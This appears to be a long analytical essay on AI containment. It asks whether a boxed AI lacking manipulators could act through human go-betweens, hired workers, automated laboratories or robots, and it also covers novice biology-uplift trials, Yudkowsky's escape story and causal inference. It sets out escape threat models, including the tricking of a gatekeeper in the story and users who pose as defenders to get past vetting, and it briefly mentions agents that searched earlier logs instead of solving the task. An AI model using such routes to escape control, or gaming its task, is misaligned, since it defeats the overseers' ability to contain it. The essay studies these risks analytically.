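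*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) identifies a limit that has nothing to do with programs that never stop. It applies to an AI that wants to help a defender against an attacker but can't tell which of the two is asking. In one example, a user says that a coworker may be trying to make them unhappy and asks what tactics to expect. The answer would be equally useful to someone who wanted to make a coworker unhappy.

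Their main theorem concerns games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It assumes that the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender, and that both see the same advice. Once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, computing the best attack is comparatively easy. So an AI that always tells defenders enough to find their best strategy also tells attackers enough to find theirs, in every game of this kind. The AI in this theorem has no manipulators and means well, but its advice can still do harm.

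The AI's owners could avoid the theorem's conclusion by vetting its users or having it give less than perfect advice. But an attacker could get past the vetting by behaving like a defender for several conversations and then asking for what they really wanted. In some other games, the AI can choose which facts to reveal so that it helps only the defender.

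## People and laboratories acting for an AI that has no hands

An AI that can communicate but can't handle objects needs a person to act on its advice, and the advice harms nobody until someone does. Yudkowsky and Soares count anyone who carries out an AI's instructions as its arms and legs. In their example, the AI may talk only to a person called Alice. Its owners want technology that no human could have invented, so she has to carry out many steps that she doesn't understand.

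Alice is only doing her job, unlike the gatekeepers in the role-play games, who were trying to keep the AI in its box. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore doesn't require that a clever enough AI could manipulate any gatekeeper, although they think it probably could and readers often take the example to mean that.

### What has to be true of Alice

The argument works only if Alice follows the instructions, can't check what they will do, and can learn enough from words to carry them out.

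Someone who consults a boxed AI will follow at least some of its advice, because an oracle whose advice nobody takes is useless. But she can choose which advice to follow. If she asks for the proof of a theorem, she doesn't have to build anything, and a computer can check every line.

A researcher can check some of an AI's instructions better than others. Suppose the AI gives her the recipe for a cancer drug. She can test it on mice to see whether it shrinks their tumours, as she asked, but that won't show what else the drug might do ten years later. She could insist on ingredients that chemists already understand, or wait for long trials, but either rule would make the AI slower and less useful. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be right that she couldn't check the instructions for a machine that no human could have designed, though much of what people would want from a superintelligence is more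 ordinary than that.

How much words can convey is a question for experiment, and there are now some experiments.

### Hired eyes and hired hands

AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, already ask people for help with the physical world. A car insurer's agent can open a claim but needs the driver to photograph the dent. In *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at Cambridge, collects such cases and calls the list of things an agent can ask of a person a "Human API", after the interfaces through which one program calls on another. One user's agent reportedly rang more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients, and the employees who answered had never agreed to take part in a survey.

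The people in these cases serve as the AI's senses because they look at something and report it, as when someone photographs the water level under a bridge. A person serves as a manipulator when they change something because the AI asked, such as by opening a sluice gate. Sensing can easily turn into manipulation. For instance, Bhatt's examples of sensing include moving an object that blocks a security camera.

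A person who only reports to an AI can help it plan, but does no damage directly. If she also acts for the AI, it can ask her to change one thing and then tell it what happened. This lets the AI intervene in the world and see the result, though only very slowly.

Agents can also hire people through RentAHuman, a website for physical and online jobs that opened in February 2026. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined all 303 jobs visible there on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker. Of the jobs, 99 were posted through software channels rather than the ordinary web page, but people can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI posted them. Two accounts looked like agents. One, called Clawdia, wanted an urgent delivery, but Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't rule out a person behind it.

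Workers submitted 50,953 applications, but they seem to have completed little work. The site listed 37 jobs as completed, and 35 of those had no record of anyone filling them. More than nine in ten of the jobs were open to remote workers, so few of them needed someone to do physical work in a particular place.

Workers on the site have no reliable way to know who they are working for. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used a software channel. Workers also see only their own task, so one who collects a parcel and another who photographs a building may not know that they are working on the same plan. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent which hires people gains their physical abilities, such as driving cars and moving objects, while each party in the chain bears only a little of the responsibility.

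A properly boxed AI couldn't use such a site, since it would need a network connection and money. It can act only through Alice, but she can hire people too.

### How well words guide hands

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the important details that nobody writes down and people learn by watching others. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* explains how this affects the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. AI changes that risk a lot if the hard part is finding information, but less, at least for now, if the hard part is work that takes feel and years of practice.

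*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far, a randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not language models, and the rest could also use the leading models of the time, with the safety classifiers off. Staff taught everyone to work safely but otherwise gave no guidance.

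Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both a somewhat lower success rate and one more than twice as high.

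So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the model group and 12 per cent of the others to finish.

A more basic limit, for the argument about Alice, is that the trial measures what a mid-2025 model adds to the internet, not how much words can do. The people without models still had articles, forums and videos, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The total number of people who finished is probably more relevant. Only 9 of 153 did, after up to 156 hours each, with all the written and filmed advice they could find.

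Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the transcripts and notebooks and found that poor manual skill only partly explained why novices failed. One of the tasks began with a choice of materials and method that needed no laboratory skill. By the original count, 56 people in the model group chose the right materials, and 12 of them (21 per cent) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent.

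The models often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41 per cent may be a little too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful with their hands. Even so, a repeat of the trial with current models would probably find a larger effect. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), adds that such trials measure people's skill at using a model as well as the model's ability. For instance, two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

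Other studies are consistent with this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems that could be solved on a computer, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of this kind of work tried a basic procedure with bacteria. The results tended to favour the group with AI, but according to the comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), they couldn't settle much with ten participants.

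Guiding a novice is the hardest case for an AI that has only words. The owners of a superintelligence would be much more likely to use a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and lacks only the idea, which is easy to convey in writing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes early cases in which AI already drives the design of experiments and people do the physical work. Words may therefore be enough to direct skilled people, even though they are a poor way to train a novice.

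### A model in charge of a laboratory

People have much less to do in a laboratory that runs itself. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory belonging to the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make a standard protein more cheaply, using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, software checked that the machines could make them, and robots mixed and measured them. GPT-5 then used the results to plan the next batch.

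Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The best one cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the best earlier published result of $698, and yielded 27 per cent more protein.

People did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. When GPT-5 wrote in its notes that supposedly identical samples were giving very different results, staff changed the stock solutions and tested them by hand. They also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and improved the cell extract between rounds. Before the fourth round, they gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper with the earlier record. For the final comparison, they filled small tubes by hand. Both GPT-5 and the staff therefore contributed to the saving.

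Whether an AI has manipulators can depend entirely on who or what receives its output. GPT-5 wrote only text, but Ginkgo's software turned the model's files into instructions for machines, which makes the laboratory a manipulator. A technician could instead have read the same files as advice.

The software check also restricted GPT-5 to a fixed list of ingredients, volumes and plate layouts. It was meant to catch designs that made no sense or that the machines couldn't carry out. But a short list of permitted acts is also a fairly good way to let a boxed AI act on the world to a limited extent, provided somebody has thought hard about what those acts could do in combination.

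Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes a similar system, in which AI agents design molecules to stick to cancer targets, test them with laboratory robots and use the results to design better ones. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), the system at one point mistook a molecule for an improvement, until added control samples showed that the molecule wasn't recognising its target at all. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Rereading could not have exposed the mistake. The system is still a research prototype, and people check the designs and watch the robots.

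Such laboratories still depend on people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) counts laboratories among the clearest cases of language models affecting the physical world, but points out that they work within narrow bounds and rely on instruments and procedures that engineers spent years on. Even then things break, and the headline of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, gives a fair idea of how the work is currently divided.

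The models also have trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked each agent which experiment to run. The best agent met 40.8 per cent of the criteria, which the researchers had drawn from what the laboratory actually did. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) similarly found that models did worse where a task called for an expert's sense of the most likely explanation or the best approach, so tacit knowledge evidently includes judgement as well as manual skill.

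A superintelligence would choose experiments better than people do, so for such a machine the hands would matter more than the judgement.

### What a go-between costs

Working through people slows an AI down. It can write a page of instructions in seconds, but then it has to wait while a person finds the right bottle. An AI with hands of any kind would still have to wait for reactions to finish, which took about 20 hours for the protein mixtures in the Ginkgo laboratory.

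People also make mistakes, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of steps in a plan. If Alice gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, she completes a 20-step plan without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). At 99 per cent per step, the figure is 82 per cent. If she can report each failure and try again, the AI can overcome most of this problem. Alice is therefore far more useful to the AI if she sends back careful notes and photographs than if she silently does as she is told. She is also more dangerous if the AI's goals are bad.

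Alice may also become suspicious and ask what a step is for, refuse to do it, or mention it to a colleague. This suspicion is the main protection that people provide and machines don't, but it weakens over time. Bhatt describes how a content moderator who gets too many flagged posts from an AI may start to approve them by default. He suggests that agents should log every request they make of a person and have a limit on requests per hour. He means to reduce the burden on people, but both rules would also help contain an AI, because the limit gives Alice time to think and the log gives other people something to inspect.

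Capable robots would remove most of these difficulties. An AI could have a robot carry a drum across a yard without a worker wondering why. Once one robot has learned a skill, even if that took years, engineers can copy it to others of the same design without anyone having to put it into words. Robots would still have owners, who could notice what they were doing and switch them off, but that is a weaker safeguard than a suspicious person at every step.

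### Robots in late 2026

Humanoid robots are not yet common. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports an estimate from Counterpoint Research that manufacturers shipped over 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and over 38,000 in the year up to then. That is about one new robot for every 200,000 people. Most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and other public places.

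Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes most humanoids as either research and showpiece machines or early workers in factories and warehouses. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, finds it hard to tell what they can do, because the robots in impressive videos are usually controlled remotely by a person or following a routine that engineers programmed in advance. He also names cost as an obstacle. Others expect fast progress. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon already runs a large AI model on 500 robots, and The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests that humanoids may go into homes first.

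For now, an AI that wanted physical work done would do much better with people than with robots, because people are skilled, cheap to hire and everywhere. That could change within the lifetime of a box built today. If a town has thousands of capable robots on the network, Alice could give the AI thousands of manipulators just by copying one program from its screen. Removing the AI's own arms would then not make it much harder for the AI to get others.

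### Taking away the hands, and then the words

An AI without manipulators can't do anything physical without someone's cooperation. It can't act in a thousand places at once, in the middle of the night, or faster than a person can follow. It can still rely on whatever people are willing to do for it, which could include building factories and weapons, since people built all the existing ones.

How much safety comes from taking away an AI's manipulators depends mostly on the people who would act for it. If the AI can reach only unskilled helpers, the novice trial suggests that taking away manipulators removes a large part of the threat, though less than it did with the models of 2025. If a well-equipped laboratory is eager to carry out the AI's designs, taking them away removes rather little. Having to work through people would still slow the AI down and give a few of them the chance to notice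 something odd, which could help a great deal if they are looking for it and are free to stop. But it does not protect against a plan that looks good to everyone involved, which a superintelligence could presumably produce.

Preventing the AI from communicating as well removes nearly all of the remaining risk. An AI that can neither act nor give instructions can't use Alice, a hired stranger or a robot, however intelligent it is. There may still be an accidental channel to the outside, and people may still open the box or build something they found when they looked inside the machine.

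A box is therefore safe mostly because it prevents the AI from communicating, rather than because the AI has no hands. Keepers who want some use from the AI can relax this restriction gradually, starting with answers that people can check before acting on them, such as mathematical proofs, and leaving instructions for making things until last.

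## A superintelligence that sees only a falling apple

An AI that can see but can't communicate still learns, and what it learns will matter if anyone ever lets it communicate. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could learn an enormous amount from very little data. He argued for this in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, in which humans are the ones in the box.

### A message in the stars

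The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, stars begin to change, one each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as ones and zeros. The sequence nearly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a picture whose rows each have 512 cells of 32 bits. After 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits, the stars stop changing. The message is half a megabyte and has taken about a month and a half to arrive.

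Scientists have ten years to study the picture before the next one comes. To avoid fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Two theories do well. In one, the grid is a flat view of objects in five-dimensional space. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. The second picture shows small movements that fit the five-dimensional objects but look nothing like the automaton. The third shows how the movements are speeding up or slowing down, and the physicists have to heavily revise their equations. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

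Millennia later, people realise that the senders are trying to teach them the word "rock". The senders are rather dim aliens who run our universe as a simulation, and their time passes far more slowly than ours. People eventually persuade the aliens to give them internet access, then trick one alien into mixing some vials that came in the post. The escape takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity.

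The alien with the vials does the same job as Alice. Before the aliens explain how to signal back, people spend about a million years making plans they can't carry out.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would, by the third frame, be treating general relativity (Einstein's theory that matter and energy curve space and time) as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not as its favourite.

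The people in the story had bodies, laboratories and a physics of their own before the first star flickered, advantages that a new AI might lack. Yudkowsky answers that mathematics would be enough. Mathematicians who had never seen a three-dimensional world would still have thought of projecting one onto a flat grid, and Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it. Yudkowsky seems to be right about the mathematics. In May 2026, as 张 reports, an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years, and it didn't need to observe anything to do it. Physics is harder to do without observation, because many laws are consistent but only some of them describe our world.

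### How much one bit can tell

Yudkowsky's superintelligence is "Bayesian", which means it gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely the observed event would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose you think it equally likely that dropped things always go down or that they go at random in one of four directions, including down. You drop a cup and it goes down. The chance of that was 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/4 under the second, so the probabilities of the two hypotheses become 80 and 20 per cent.

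Bayes' rule needs starting probabilities. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, supplies them by treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2^−*n*, so each extra bit halves the weight. This favours simple explanations but doesn't rule out complicated ones. As data come in, the reasoner discards every program whose output doesn't match and uses the rest to predict what comes next.

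No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. It involves infinitely many programs, and the halting problem means that no general method can determine which of them will ever produce the next piece of output. Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction as an upper limit on what any mind could learn from its data, and he thinks the scientists in his story fall far short of that limit.

He also accepts that each bit "cannot be expected to eliminate more than half" of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of *p* predict a 1 and the rest predict a 0. A 1 then has a chance of *p* and eliminates 1 − *p*, while a 0 has a chance of 1 − *p* and eliminates *p*. On average the bit eliminates 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of a half when *p* is a half. A very surprising bit can eliminate much more, but such bits are rare by definition.

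If every bit of the first alien picture halved the possibilities, the picture could single out one hypothesis from 2^4,194,304, a number with more than 1.2 million digits. Real pictures rule out far fewer possibilities, because most of their bits are easy to guess. One frame from a webcam with 1,280 by 720 pixels has about 22 million bits, five times as many as the alien picture, but most pixels look like their neighbours and most frames look like the one before. Yudkowsky grants that a repetitive message carries no more information than a compressed version of it, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. His claim therefore depends on how closely the pixels of a falling apple are correlated with the laws of gravity.

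### What the frames show

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal concluded in 2023 that the claim about the apple is wrong, or at least misleading.

A superintelligence would learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its middle move further across the picture than marks near its edge. Some marks vanish round one side while new ones appear on the other. A clever enough observer could work out from this that a solid object is turning in three dimensions.

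With a third frame, the observer can also measure acceleration. If the apple's heights in the three frames are *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, the distance it falls grows by 2*h*₂ − *h*₁ − *h*₃ from one interval to the next. At 30 frames a second, this is about 11 millimetres, or more than 20 pixels if each pixel covers half a millimetre. The observer would know the acceleration only in pixels and frames, since it has no ruler or clock. It also couldn't test whether the acceleration was constant until it saw a fourth frame, because any three heights fit some constant acceleration.

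After that, returns diminish quickly. titotal asks what frame 2,001 could add to the first 2,000, and points out that a better camera doesn't help if the lens cap is on.

An AI that knew apples speed up steadily would still be far from knowing why. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Objects might have some hidden property like electric charge, or they might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation seems to assume much more than these, because it requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, with its centre thousands of kilometres away.

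Some readers of titotal's post thought Newton's law of gravity was a more natural guess than this suggests. An observer who assumes that the world continues beyond the edge of the picture might well think of a planet. A force that weakens with the square of the distance is also a natural guess in three dimensions, because it spreads out over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. titotal agreed that the guess was worth considering, but asked what evidence three frames could give that gravity varies with distance at all. They give practically none, because the Earth's pull grows by only about one part in three million over a fall of one metre.

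### Two apples half a metre apart

If all masses attract each other, two apples that fall side by side should drift together. On a webcam they don't seem to, so the video looks like evidence against Newton's law of gravity to someone who has never heard of the Earth.

Two falling apples do attract each other, but far too weakly to see. Newton's law gives the force as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *G* is 6.67 × 10^−11 in standard units. For two apples of 0.1 kg that are half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons, which accelerates each apple at about 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second per second. If nothing else acted on them, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, and they would meet after about 30 hours. A pixel that covers half a millimetre is more than 350,000 times as wide as that movement, and a falling apple leaves the picture in well under ten seconds.

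titotal's own figures contain some slips, such as an acceleration ten times too small and a wait of five days before the apples meet. The corrected figures are a little kinder to the webcam but don't affect the conclusion.

A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the two apples. Even a superintelligence might not be able to average out the wind over an enormous number of videos, because two apples close together change the flow of air around them, which may push them together or apart in the same way every time. Averaging cannot remove an error that is always in the same direction.

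In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a room. He hung a rod with a small lead ball at each end from a thin wire, put balls of about 160 kg each beside them, and shielded the apparatus from draughts. The rod could turn only sideways, so the Earth's downward pull didn't turn it, and Cavendish could calculate the tiny force between the balls from how far the wire twisted. He needed equipment designed to separate this one force from all the others, and as titotal says, nobody could run such an experiment by accident.

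### Having the idea and having grounds for it

Yudkowsky wrote that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, while titotal argues that it would have no good reason to believe it. Both can be right. Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory as a hypothesis before the first frame arrives, so by that standard Yudkowsky's claim is true, but the apple contributes almost nothing. titotal objects that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations, and that what matters is whether the observer knows enough to use them.

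For comparing two theories, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

odds after seeing the data = odds before × (chance of the data on theory A ÷ chance of the data on theory B)

If Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same pixels, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Neither a longer video of the same kind nor more intelligence will change them.

The answer therefore depends on the starting odds, which are set by how simple each theory is. One reader argued that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind very familiar with curved geometry. titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and that a programmer who only wanted a falling apple would use a constant downward pull instead of either theory. The reader thought this confused a law that is short to state with one that is quick to compute. Solomonoff induction partly supports each of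 them, because its starting odds don't depend on how long a program takes to run but do depend on the program's whole length, including the code that solves the equations.

The program must also turn the law into a picture. Another reader pointed out that this means describing a planet, an apple and a camera, which takes many more bits than the law. Someone in the discussion guessed that the basic laws of physics would fit into a kilobyte and the rest into about a megabyte, so a gigabyte of video might be plenty. That seems possible for a long film of a forest with weather and a sky. But for three frames of an apple, a program that moves a red shape down the screen is surely shorter than one that includes the Earth.

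titotal had also played a trick. The apple and the grass that illustrated the post were computer graphics, and the software behind them contained neither theory of gravity. An AI that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures. A reader answered that the existence of a picture is itself a clue, because it implies a universe with someone in it who makes pictures of apples. This is a good point, but nobody knows how many possible sets of laws would allow for such a person.

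The accelerating spaceship is more interesting than titotal makes it. In *LLMs can't jump*, a Google DeepMind paper, Zahavy (2026) recounts that in 1907 Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, which he later called his happiest thought and which led him to general relativity. An observer who can't tell whether the apple is falling or the floor is rising has come across the same idea. That counts in favour of Yudkowsky's claim as he worded it, but it gives the observer no grounds for choosing Einstein's theory over Newton's.

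Those grounds came from astronomical observations. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's theory doesn't explain 43 arcseconds of that turning per century, about a hundredth of a degree (titotal gives 38 arcseconds). General relativity does. It also predicts that light passing the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse.

Newton worked out his law of gravity from observations of the Moon and the planets, more than a century before Cavendish built his apparatus. The planets travel through almost empty space, so air doesn't disturb their motion. A telescope would therefore have helped the boxed AI learn about gravity more than a robot arm would, though somebody else would have to build it and decide where to point it. The same goes for light. One reader suggested that the apple's colours would reveal more physics than its fall, and titotal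 replied that a webcam measures only three broad bands of colour, but that an instrument that recorded the full spectrum might lead to the idea that light comes in packets.

At least one existing AI model has failed to find the law of gravity despite a good view of the planets. 张 describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model came up with a different wrong law of gravity for each system.

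An experiment doesn't always settle the matter either. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley used an excellent apparatus to split a beam of light and look for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. They detected no such motion, but the result fitted two theories. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recalls that Hendrik Lorentz explained it by supposing that objects shrink in the direction they travel, while Einstein later explained it without the ether.

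### A library from 1911

titotal admits that no real AI would have as little to go on as a few frames. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much richer case as a test of whether an AI has reached human-level general intelligence. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a similar test for scientific breakthroughs in general.

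A library from 1911 has almost everything that the apple lacks. It contains Riemann's geometry and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. It also contains observations that people had already made with telescopes and specially built apparatus. Astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit turns slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and experimenters had shown, to about one part in a billion, that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate.

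Zahavy doubts that a language model could use all this to invent the theory. He says such models are good at deduction, which is working out the consequences of known rules, and at induction, which is finding a rule that fits many cases. Einstein needed abduction, which is inventing a new explanation for something puzzling, and he had very little data to prompt it. Newton's theory was so accurate that when Mercury's orbit didn't match its predictions, astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. A program that only looked for the shortest summary of the data might well have added Vulcan too.

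Zahavy thinks that Einstein made the leap by imagining physical sensations, and that an AI would need a simulated world to do the same. This gives some support to the embodiment thesis, but only to the version that allows a simulated body. Zahavy's account of the history also gives data a larger role than his argument does, since Einstein abandoned his 1913 draft theory partly because it failed to explain Mercury's orbit.

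Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if it were given Einstein's physical assumptions. A library that runs to 1911 includes Einstein's "happiest thought" of 1907, so the AI would already have part of the insight it is supposed to reach. Ending the library at 1906 would be a harder test.

No published attempt has yet passed this test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. 张 reports that Hla gave it descriptions of some observations that had puzzled physicists, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. One of its answers about how light knocks electrons out of metal was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea. Mostly it failed, producing phrases that sounded like old physics books. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction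 RL v6* describes a version trained further to reason about why such observations don't fit the old physics. But Hla already knew which observations would turn out to matter, while a physicist in 1900 had to find that out.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on English text from before 1931. It can't be used for Hassabis's test, because general relativity was already 15 years old by then, but researchers can test whether it comes up with later inventions. In one early trial, they showed it a few examples of computer programs and asked it to write new ones. It succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples, such as changing a plus to a minus so that a program for encoding messages would decode them instead.

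Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Talkie can produce facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, probably because some documents in the collection had the wrong date or a modern introduction. Telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge works no better, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks with descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A model trained only on old text should assign lower probabilities to descriptions of later events, and the models' probabilities did begin to fall around their cut-off dates.

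These failures are weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the models are small and their training text is poor. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from text produced by ordinary scanning software as from text that people had copied out by hand. Some simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. They estimate that they could collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind the models of late 2026. The strongest models have all read about general relativity, so for now only much weaker models can be tested on whether they would discover it themselves.

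One way around this is to invent a world whose laws aren't in any book. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, has set AI agents to work out the rules of hidden simulated worlds. In early runs, some of the agents searched logs of previous attempts instead.

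## Learning what causes what by watching alone

If two theories of gravity predict the same pictures of a falling apple, a longer video won't show which is right. The problem is worse for cause and effect, because two causal theories can fit everything anyone will ever observe equally well and still differ on what would happen if somebody changed something. To intervene is to set some part of the world to a chosen value and see what follows. An AI with senses but no manipulators can't do this, so it has to work out causes from what it happens to observe.

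### Two models of the same data

Suppose an AI has records of how much many thousands of people exercise (*X*) and how good their moods are (*Y*). Both scales have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and people who exercise more tend to be in better moods. At least two models would explain this:

- In model A, exercise affects mood. *X* follows the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and *Y* = 0.8*X* + noise, where the noise is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.36.
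- In model B, mood affects exercise. *Y* follows the standard normal distribution, and *X* = 0.8*Y* + noise of the same kind.

In model A, the variance of *Y* is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of *X* and *Y*, which measures how much they vary together, is 0.8. Model B has the same variances and covariance. For bell curves like these, the means, variances and covariance determine the probability of every possible set of records, so the two models fit any records equally well. For example, both predict that people with an exercise score of 2 have an average mood of 1.6.

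Suppose a doctor picks people at random and makes them exercise until their score is 2. In model A, their average mood rises to 1.6. In model B, their average mood stays at 0, because the doctor has overridden the effect of mood on exercise, and exercise doesn't affect mood.

An AI with only the records could never find out which model was right. A preference for simple theories wouldn't help, because the models are equally simple.

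A third possibility is that good health improves both exercise and mood, and that neither affects the other. With suitable numbers, this model also fits the records perfectly. The doctor's experiment couldn't distinguish it from model B, since mood would stay at 0 in both. Someone would have to cheer people up and see whether they exercised more.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with medical examples. For seeing, the question is what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. For doing, it is whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache. For imagining, it is whether the aspirin stopped my headache or the headache would have gone away anyway.

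Pearl writes *P*(*Y* | *X* = 2) for the chance of *Y* among cases where *X* happens to be 2, and *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = 2)) for the chance of *Y* after somebody sets *X* to 2. Models A and B give the same value for *P*(*Y* | *X* = 2) but different values for *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = 2)).

A lack of correlation can also mislead. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, half the patients who take a treatment survive, and so do half of those who don't, so the treatment looks useless. But giving it to everyone could raise survival from a half to three quarters, if it would save a quarter of all patients and none of those patients currently take it.

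Even experiments don't settle questions about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that in a perfect randomized trial, half the patients survive with a drug and half survive without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have lived. The trial's results would be the same in both cases. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case, and would have lived without it in the second.

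### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such examples are typical of structural causal models. A structural causal model lists some variables, gives a rule that determines each one from the others and from outside factors, and assigns probabilities to the outside factors. For almost any such model, another model matches it on everything at one of Pearl's levels but differs on some questions at the next level up, so complete information at the lower level isn't enough to answer those questions.

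"Almost any" here means that if you draw a model at random, by any method that spreads the probability smoothly over all of them, the chance of drawing an exception is zero. Exceptions can still exist, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly a half even though a half is one of the numbers. Bareinboim and colleagues give an exception in which a coin toss decides *X*, and *Y* always copies *X*. Experiments on that system also settle every question about what would have happened.

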